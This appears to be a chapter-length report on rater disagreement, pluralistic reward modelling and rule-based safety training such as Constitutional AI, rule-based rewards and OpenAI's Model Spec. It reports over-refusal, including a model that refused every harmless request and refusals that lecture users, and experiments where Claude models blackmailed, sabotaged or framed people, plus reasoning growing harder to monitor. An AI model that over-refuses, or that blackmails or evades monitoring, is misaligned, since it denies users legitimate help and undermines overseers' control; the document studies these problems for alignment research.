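Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, kept the information that Anthropic's data lack. They first asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to describe their background, their values and how they thought a chatbot should behave. Each participant then aimed to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response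 on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. No guideline described a good response. Every score has a code that links it to the participant's profile.

The researchers used this design to test what happens when different people choose one model for everyone. In one simulation, 100 White Americans picked the model they rated highest on average. The US sample as a whole liked the result better than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-White participants liked it less. The average rating can therefore rise even when a minority is less satisfied. Even the most popular model was US participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the options.

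PRISM is better evidence about contested values than about dangerous requests. Its participants talked about abortion, religion and elections, and very little of the text is toxic. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Still, few datasets link ratings to the people who gave them in this way. DICES is another, and it gives the backgrounds of several raters for each conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) reused the PRISM data in experiments on fine-tuning models for individual users.

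### What a three-to-two vote teaches a reward model

Suppose five raters compare the lock-picking lesson from earlier with the refusal, and three prefer the lesson. A soft label records this as 0.6. If Δ is the lesson's score minus the refusal's, the training penalty is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of this penalty is σ(Δ) − 0.6. It is zero when the model predicts that 60% of raters will prefer the lesson, at Δ = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

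A majority label records only that the lesson won. The penalty becomes −log σ(Δ), with a slope of σ(Δ) − 1. Because σ never quite reaches 1, a larger gap always lowers the penalty, and training keeps pushing the gap up until something stops it. One common brake is regularisation, an extra penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. With only these two responses to score, the gap settles as follows:

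| Regularisation strength λ | Gap with soft label | Gap with majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.91 |
| 0 | 0.41 | No limit |

At λ = 0.01, the model trained on the majority label predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the lesson, but only 60% did. The error would usually be smaller in a real reward model, because similar pairs with different winners also affect the score.

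The developer could instead train on all five votes as separate examples. Three of them add −log σ(Δ) to the penalty and two add −log σ(−Δ). The total is five times the soft-label penalty, so without regularisation the gap that minimises it is again 0.41.

Keeping raters' votes therefore does not necessarily preserve their viewpoints. A pooled model learns 0.41 whether the two objectors are the same people on every question about locks, perhaps because burglars have broken into their homes, or a different pair each time. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint about soft labels, arguing that a designer usually needs to know how many people disagree, who they are and why.

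### Predicting each rater separately

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a system to predict each rater's label separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The language model BERT converted each post into a list of numbers, and 18 small output layers each used those numbers to predict one rater's label. Each layer learned only from its own rater's labels, but BERT learned from everyone's. For a new post, the system predicts 18 judgements, which a developer can inspect or merge.

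When its 18 predictions were combined by majority vote, the system had an F1 score of 59.5, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful, which rose from 50% to 59%, with the share of hateful posts that were flagged, which fell from 69% to 60%. The new system missed one post that said it was OK to be a Nazi, though all of the post's raters had called it hateful and the majority-label model had flagged it. A developer who fears missed harm more than false alarms might prefer the majority-label model. The new system's clearer benefit was that disagreement among its predictions matched disagreement among raters better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, which would help a developer choose which posts to send to a person.

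Jury learning also predicts individual raters' scores, then lets someone choose which raters count. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their model takes in a comment and the rater's identity and background, and predicts a score from 0 to 4. A moderator then specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with three jurors from each of four racial groups. The system draws matching raters from the pool and averages their predicted scores. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median.

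Jury learning's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier was especially inaccurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning cut to 0.65. When Gordon and colleagues removed the raters' individual identities and kept only their backgrounds, jury learning's overall error rose to 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the individual, so a developer that records only race, gender and politics will lose much of the disagreement it wanted to keep.

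Sixteen content moderators designed juries that changed, on average, about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changes tended to be on comments that had divided the original raters. But the juries used a different model as well as a different mix of raters, so their composition may explain only part of the 14%. The comparison also can't show that the new decisions were better, since the raters disagreed about which decisions were right.

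### How pooled comparisons become scores

Most reward models do not receive the rater's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input. They proved that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the alternatives. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up.)

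For example, the lock question could have a third response that explains how locks work but leaves out the picking technique. Three raters might rank the lesson first, the explanation second and the refusal last, while two rank the explanation first, the refusal second and the lesson last.

| Response | Preferred to lesson | Preferred to account | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
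| Lesson | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Account | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The lesson beats both alternatives head to head, but the account gets the highest Borda count, a compromise many people would welcome. The lesson's three supporters could overturn that result by lying. If they rank the account last, its Borda count drops to 0.4, the refusal's rises to 0.5, and the lesson wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

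A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers gain 1 point each when the chatbot leaves the grants out, and the other 20%, who are low-income students, lose 20 points each because they don't learn how to afford college. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 points, a net harm. But 80% of customers prefer the omission, so its score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap would still be 1.39 if each low-income student lost 2,000 points.

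Soft labels don't capture how strongly raters feel, because a label of 0.8 is still only a share of votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. PRISM's sliders record strength of feeling, but one person's 90 may mean the same as another's 70, and some researchers doubt that such ratings reflect real preferences. Counting strength of feeling also gives more influence to anyone who feels strongly or pretends to. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

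### Giving a response a range of scores

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a range. In one version, the reward model gives each response an average score μ and a spread *s*, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. If raters are divided over a response, the model can give it a wide spread, whereas an ordinary model can only move its score towards the others. The developer can then be cautious and judge a response by the bottom of its range. A response that some raters love and others find dangerous will do badly on this measure.

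Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data. Half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless, but the model received no label showing which question the rater had answered. They then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful response from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. For a version that divided the range of scores into fixed steps, the figure was 32% when responses were judged by their average scores and 13% when they were judged by the bottom 1% of the range. The improvement therefore came from the cautious scoring. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was only slightly lower, at 66% against 68% for the standard model.

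This experiment mixed two instructions, not two groups of people with different values. It suggests that a developer can detect conflicting standards in its data even if nobody recorded them, which would be useful when raters interpret the same guideline differently. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect a small minority's objections.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups of raters want different things, a chatbot trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what a distinctive group wants. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the raters shrinks. To illustrate this, they used GPT-4 to simulate raters, each assigned one of two preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

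| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 : 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 : 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 : 1 | 72% | 42% |

At a ratio of two to one, the model already predicts the minority's choices no better than a coin toss would.

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts raters into groups without using their backgrounds. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices, and retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices. It repeats the assignment and retraining until the groups stop changing. Then, at every step of training the chatbot, it finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

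In one test, the resulting chatbot beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. With a single reward model and ten raters from the first group for each one from the second, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The minority therefore gained about 15 percentage points at no loss to the majority. But GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, the test used only 50 prompts, and real people rarely divide into two clear groups.

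The preferences in the paper's smaller experiment were also easy to reconcile. One group liked positive film reviews and the other liked short ones, and a review can be both. Disputes about harm are often harder to reconcile, since a chatbot can't both explain how to pick a lock and refuse to explain it. In 2025, *MPO* showed that MaxMin-RLHF generalises an older method that optimises a weighted mix of rewards. It said both had "notable practical limitations" and proposed mixing preferences in a post-processing step instead.

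### Kinds of pluralistic alignment

The methods above are meant to produce different behavior in the finished model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses Sorensen and colleagues' classification of three aims for a model that reflects diverse values. The examples here are for a user who asks whether it is wrong to joke about religion.

| Kind | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Cover the range of reasonable answers | Set out the main views for and against |
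| Steerable | Take the perspective that the user requests | Answer as a devout believer might |
| Distributional | Match the spread of views in a population | Give each answer as often as the public would |

*Modular Pluralism* combines a large language model with six smaller ones, each fine-tuned on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. The small models comment on a question, and the large one summarises the comments, picks the one that fits the requested perspective, or averages the answers they lead to. This raised coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average. A developer can also add a small model for a neglected community without retraining the large one. But the small models learned from media rather than raters, so they may represent a community's publications better than its members.

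These aims suit questions of opinion better than decisions about whether to refuse. If a distributional model gave the lock-picking lesson 60% of the time, to match the three-to-two vote, someone planning a burglary who asked three times would have a 94% chance of getting it. An Overton model could describe the arguments about publishing such lessons, but it would still have to provide the lesson or withhold it.

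### Objections about cost, sparse data and dangerous views

Keeping disagreement can be expensive. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that averaged 70 minutes, or nearly £16,000 for 1,500 people. An AI company could afford that, though PRISM is far smaller than a commercial dataset. The extra computing time can be small. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained their system with 18 output layers in 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 minutes for the ordinary model. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and gave worse results. A developer that already collects one label per comparison can do much of what perspectivists ask for at almost no expense by storing a code for the rater next to each label.

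A harder problem is that most raters label only a small part of the data. In a second experiment, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used 82 raters' labels for emotions in Reddit posts. Some raters never marked a given emotion as present, so their output layers had no positive examples to train on. The per-rater system scored lower than the ordinary model on four of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the per-rater system scored higher on four of six, although the differences were mostly within the variation between runs.

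Gordon and colleagues reply that a model can borrow information from similar raters, as a film recommendation service does for someone who has rated few films. They acknowledge that too much borrowing could erase unusual perspectives. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, then models each group instead of each person. The group models outperformed both majority vote and individual models, and needed less computing than the individual models. This is probably the best recent answer to sparse data, at least for classifying text. But a grouping method may place a lone rater who recognises coded threats with people who don't, and so lose the kind of minority view that perspectivism was meant to preserve.

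The strongest objection is that some views would permit serious harm. If a group of raters wanted bomb-making instructions, every refusal would leave that group the worst off, and MaxMin-RLHF would train the chatbot to please it. Gordon and colleagues admit that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They reply that ordinary training has the same weakness but hides it, whereas a jury's composition is an explicit choice. They want organisations to publish that choice and let the people affected challenge it, much as lawyers in US courts can object to the removal of a juror.

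Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback. Some people want chatbots that act human despite evidence that this can harm users, and some want a chatbot to argue for their side in a debate where others want neutrality. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about disagreements before merging them, but they offer no test for which preferences to exclude. Cautious scoring avoids the bomb-making problem, since enthusiasts can't raise the bottom of a response's range. But it gives objectors something close to a veto, so a few people who object to harmless content could cause over-refusal.

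Perspectivists can keep every label on record without acting on all of them. For instance, a developer could forbid help with weapons by a written rule and use raters' differing judgements for insults, jokes and politics. This would answer the objection about bombs, but someone would have to decide which subjects the rule covers, and that decision is itself prescriptive annotation. The lock-picking lesson, for example, could reasonably be covered by the rule or left to raters' judgements.

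Keeping raters' viewpoints also means keeping personal information about them. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover private details such as a rater's sexual orientation, and they leave open how to balance that risk against the benefits of transparency. PRISM uses codes instead of names and forbids attempts to identify participants, but these measures offer less protection in a small workforce. Only one of Anthropic's 28 regular raters was Black, so a label marked with race alone would have identified that person.

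## The case for giving the rules to a model instead of to raters

Developers depend on human labels whether they enforce one standard or keep raters' disagreement, and those labels go out of date. If a company decides to allow lock-picking lessons after all, its old comparisons will still train models to refuse them. A third approach is to write the standard down and have a language model apply it to as many responses as needed. Developers can then change the standard by editing the text and running the model again, which is quicker and cheaper than paying people to relabel the data.

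A model rater also applies the same text to the ten-thousandth response as to the first. But if it misreads a rule, it will probably make the same mistake on every response the rule applies to.

### From Constitutional AI to narrower rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) made the approach well known. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of responses under a principle, and these comparisons replaced human preference data on harmlessness, though people still supplied the comparisons on helpfulness.

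Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, point out that Anthropic drew one principle at random for each judgement, so the procedure didn't settle which principle should take priority when two conflicted. The principles were also broad. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what is harmful. Their method, developed at OpenAI, gives a model the kind of detailed instructions a company would normally write for people.

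### How an omission in the guideline made a model refuse everything

Mu and colleagues first tried human raters, who had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each request, a rater generated four responses and scored them from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a refusal, a perfect refusal scored 7, a long-winded one scored less, and anything with forbidden content scored 1. Raters also had to make the four responses diverse.

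The researchers did not specify how often the four responses to a harmless request should include a refusal as an example of a bad response, and only about a third of the harmless requests had one. Across the data, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The first model trained on these data refused every harmless request in the test set, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

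Every score in that dataset could have been correct. The problem was which responses the raters had collected, so checking their judgements against the guideline would not have revealed it. The researchers replaced one of the poorer responses to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained a second model, which did not refuse everything. This is good evidence that the selection of responses caused the original behaviour.

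In their other, more anecdotal example, some raters ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Mu and colleagues argue that vague instructions make raters fall back on personal biases, which can make models over-cautious or judgemental. They did not separately test how much of the judgemental tone came from the instructions.

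### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no statements

The alternative, rule-based rewards, starts from two documents. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy specifies the right kind of response. A request for criminal advice gets a "hard refusal", a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who wants to hurt themselves gets a "soft refusal" that acknowledges their distress. The model should comply with harmless requests.

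The researchers broke these policies into small statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model reads the request and the response and estimates the probability that each statement is true. In the researchers' experience, models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. The same statement can count for or against a response depending on the request. For example, an apology is desirable in a hard refusal but out of place in an answer to a harmless question.

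A weighted sum of these probabilities is then added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here φ is the probability that a statement is true and *w* is its weight. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the weights are +1 for refusing, −1 for judgemental language and −2 for explaining the method.

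| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Explains method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Break-in instructions | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

By helpfulness alone, the instructions would win. With the rules added, the three responses fall into the order that the policy requires.

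Nobody has to choose the weights by hand. A model writes good and bad responses to each request, the policy determines their order, and a short program adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty for every pair:

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

The penalty is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. In the table, the lecture leads the instructions by only 0.8, so that pair still has a penalty of 0.2 and the program would keep adjusting. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human labels used for the rules were on 518 responses, which the researchers marked themselves to refine the wording of the yes-or-no questions.

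Reinforcement learning uses the combined score directly, so the reward model doesn't need to learn from a new set of comparisons. If the chatbot refuses a harmless request during training, it loses points immediately, even if the older data contained many refusals. This removes the fault that had ruined the first human dataset.

### Results against human safety data

Researchers who knew the policies well compared three models without being told which was which. All three were trained on the same helpfulness data. One had no safety training, one was also trained on the corrected human safety data, and one was also trained with the rules.

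| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only if both are high. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, and the model trained on human data scored 91.7. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, almost within the margin of error of the rules' score. F1 deserves some suspicion as a measure because it ranks this model above the one given safety training with human data.

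This is partly because the test contained 283 harmless requests and only 70 that called for a hard refusal. The first percentage covers all of them, and answers to harmless requests rarely contain anything forbidden. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the model without safety training avoided forbidden content only 69% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules and 99.8% for the model trained on human labels. Someone who worries more about harm than over-refusal could reasonably choose the model trained on human labels.

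The experiment also doesn't show that models apply a policy better than people do. The human labels passed through a reward model and the rules did not, which may explain the difference. There is stronger evidence that rules are easier to update. When the team added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, over-refusal fell by about 10 percentage points without any new human comparisons.

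The method needs a capable model rater. The largest one agreed with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time, compared with 75% for a model with about 0.5% of its training compute and 44% for the smallest. Models have improved so much since 2024 that this is probably a minor obstacle now. Mu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method suits behaviour that divides into easily judged statements. It is easy to judge whether a response contains an apology, but harder to judge whether it explains slightly too much about locks.

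### Teaching the policy text itself

With rule-based rewards, the model rater reads the policy, but the chatbot learns only from the score. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) went further and trained models to recall the policy and reason about it before answering. The method has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy text, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and answers.
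2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so it learns to supply the policy from memory.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a model with access to the policy judges to be compliant.

Given the lock question, a model trained this way might recall that the policy allows general information but forbids help with a particular burglary, then check the request for signs of one. In principle, it can handle requests unlike any in its training data because it has the rule as well as examples of its application. People can also read the model's reasoning to see how it interpreted the rule.

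That last benefit may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model decides whether to refuse before it writes anything, its discussion of the policy may not explain the decision.

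### OpenAI's published specification

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which makes public much of the company's standard, ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users can't override a root rule, such as the one against helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They can override a guideline, so the model will swear a little if a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, whereas Constitutional AI drew its principles at random and had no such rule for settling conflicts.

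The document also gives worked examples of borderline cases. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first counts as a violation. Such a demand has the same judgemental tone that Mu and colleagues tried to remove.

OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The August update clarified how models should treat false premises and relate to teenagers, and dropped advice written for older models that did not reason before answering. Editing the text doesn't by itself change a model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and training may lag behind it. OpenAI wrote it mainly for human readers and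 left out some detailed policies, so outsiders can't tell exactly which text its models learned from.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives a rough idea of how well OpenAI's models comply with the company's Model Spec. The evaluation used 596 short conversations covering every section of the document that concerns text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures date from March 2026 and cover simple, everyday requests, without attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so it may have missed violations that resulted from its own misreadings.

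The grader received the whole Model Spec and, for each conversation, a short note on what compliance would mean there. Models helped write the notes, and people checked each one. Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec should be enough in theory, but that the notes made grading more accurate. So even a strong model with the full text did better when someone had already worked out how the rule applied to the case.

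### Training with cases and training with reasons

Anthropic has moved away from the short principles of 2022. The constitution it published in January 2026 mostly explains how Claude should behave and why, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether the reasons make a difference. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

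| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| Conversations advising users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct alone had surprisingly little effect. To get the explanations, the researchers added instructions to the prompt when generating the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The model trained on advice did best, even though its training examples never showed an AI in a dilemma of its own and contained about a tenth as much text as the first set of dilemmas. It also did better on a separate, broader audit, where training on the dilemmas brought no improvement.

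To make the advice data, a model drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution, much as in Constitutional AI. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after they trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs.

These results suggest a weakness in ordinary preference data, which record that a refusal was better but not the reason the guideline gave for it. Applying the results to refusals is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues studied what a model does when it has an incentive to misbehave, not which requests it declines. The responses with reasons were also better in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole improvement.

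Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak results from training on cases alone. It also suggests that the better methods, whatever their results in tests on older models, have not solved the problem at the company that developed them. OpenAI similarly warns that models can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and that techniques such as deliberative alignment, its own method, "are not a complete solution".

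### What principles leave undecided

Even a model that has learned the text perfectly must sometimes choose between principles. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "discretion." They measure it by asking, for each principle on a list, which of two responses to the same request follows it better.

| Result | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other | Two identical answers, except that one adds a racist remark |
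| Conflict | Two principles favour different responses | The lock-picking lesson is more helpful, and the refusal is less likely to assist a crime |
| Indifference | No principle favours either response | Two refusals with slightly different wording |

In consensus cases, the principles determine which response is better, and *discretion arbitrariness* is the share of these cases in which a rater chooses the other one. *Principle supremacy* is how often a rater sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. If a rater faces ten conflicts between helpfulness and crime prevention and picks the more helpful response in three, helpfulness has a supremacy of 0.3 over crime prevention.

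The researchers turn these shares into a single priority score for each principle, using the same logistic formula that links rewards to choices. Finally, *discretion discrepancy* is the share of all pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite orders.

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and to PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles and had GPT-4o decide which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs. Human raters went against a consensus among the principles in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

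The word "arbitrary" is too harsh for these raters, who had never seen the 21 principles and, at Anthropic, were following their own intuitions. The 28.9% therefore measures how far they departed from GPT-4o's reading of those principles. GPT-4o's own rate was below 1%, which is expected because it was being compared with itself.

In Anthropic's data, human raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. The next table shows how far each model's ranking differed from the human one.

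| Model | Discrepancy, Anthropic data | Discrepancy, Peking University data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, so GPT-4o reversed the human order of about 74 of them on Anthropic's data. All these models are old, and newer ones may rank the principles differently. But the comparison shows that replacing human raters with a model can change which principles take priority, even if the list stays the same.

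The reward model matched the human order fairly well, but training Llama against a reward model of this kind left Llama's order almost unchanged. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not pass human discretion on to the language model. Another explanation is that they tested Llama by having it choose between two existing responses, while RLHF trains a model to write its own. A model could write more cautiously after training and still be poor at judging responses it didn't write.

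*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) formalizes this concern. If each response is scored for harm from 0 to 1, the average harm on a fixed set of responses can differ from the average harm of the model's own responses by as much as the total variation distance between the two sets. This distance measures how differently the sets are distributed. If it is 0.1 and the fixed set averages 0.05, the model's own responses could average as much as 0.15.

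Razeghi argues mainly from hermeneutics, the philosophical theory of interpretation. Even a clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly the principle applies and how much weight it has against other principles. Somebody has to settle these questions, perhaps in the raters' instructions or in a tie-breaking rule. If the data record only which response won, nobody can later tell how they were settled. Razeghi wants developers to record the reasons, as judges do in written opinions.

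Advocates of model raters can accept most of this. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and argues that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. Human raters have to interpret principles too, and asking them to justify thousands of labels would be expensive. A model can write a justification for every label at little cost, though the justification may not be the real cause of its choice.

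### Who writes the rules

When a model applies the rules, raters lose most of their influence to the people who write them. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on the policies. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. A wider range of people has a say than when researchers wrote the InstructGPT guidelines, but they all work for OpenAI.

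*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. The organisers started the discussion with 21 statements, which Buyl and colleagues later used as their principles. Participants added more than 1,000 others. The researchers kept those with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, merged the duplicates and trained a model on the resulting constitution.

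About half of the participants' constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's text and was about as helpful and harmless. But the selection rule left out statements that divided the participants, so a perspectivist would say the project had moved majority voting from the labels to the rules.

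In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank alternative responses to sensitive requests and explain their choices. It compared these rankings with the judgements of a model applying the Model Spec, looked for patterns where they differed, and drafted amendments to the Spec. It adopted some and declined or postponed others. OpenAI attributes several improvements in the September 2025 version to this process.

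Voting on general rules is easier for the public than ranking responses, but people who agree that a chatbot should be helpful and shouldn't assist crime can still disagree about whether it should teach lock-picking. Ranking responses reveals these disagreements. Human raters have long ranked responses too, but OpenAI used the public's rankings to revise a document instead of training a reward model on them. The company still had to decide which disagreements justified changing the text.

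## Does the wording of guidelines change labels and models?

For a guideline to affect a chatbot, it must change how raters label data, and those changed labels must then change how the trained model behaves. A study can provide evidence for the first effect without testing the second.

Survey researchers established long ago that the wording of a question can change people's answers, much as the wording of guidelines might change labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) points out that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or "allow" them. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, and whether a response is harmful is often a matter of opinion.

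The second claim is harder to predict because training can shrink a difference in the labels or magnify it. Suppose a new guideline raises the share of raters who prefer a refusal from 45% to 55%. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every vote would move the refusal's lead from ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20, to +0.20. If reinforcement learning then found the best possible model for its objective, the odds of refusing would be

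$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{answer}})/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the brake that keeps the model close to its starting point. For a model that begins with even odds, the results are as follows:

| β | Refusals under the old guideline | Refusals under the new guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |

When training only weakly restrains the model from changing, a ten-point change in the labels produces a 76-point change in behaviour. But if the new guideline had raised support for refusing from 60% to 80%, a majority vote would have recorded refusal as the winner both times, and the change would not have reached the training data. Evidence about labels therefore can't show on its own how a guideline affects the model.

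### Studies of labels alone

The best-known experiment on annotation guidelines tests only their effect on labels. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
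| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The group with the short definition is the most informative because its members answered the same impersonal question as the group with full guidelines, yet agreed no more than people who gave their personal feelings. The two low-agreement groups also did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Asking about "criteria" apparently has little effect unless raters also learn in detail what the criteria are.

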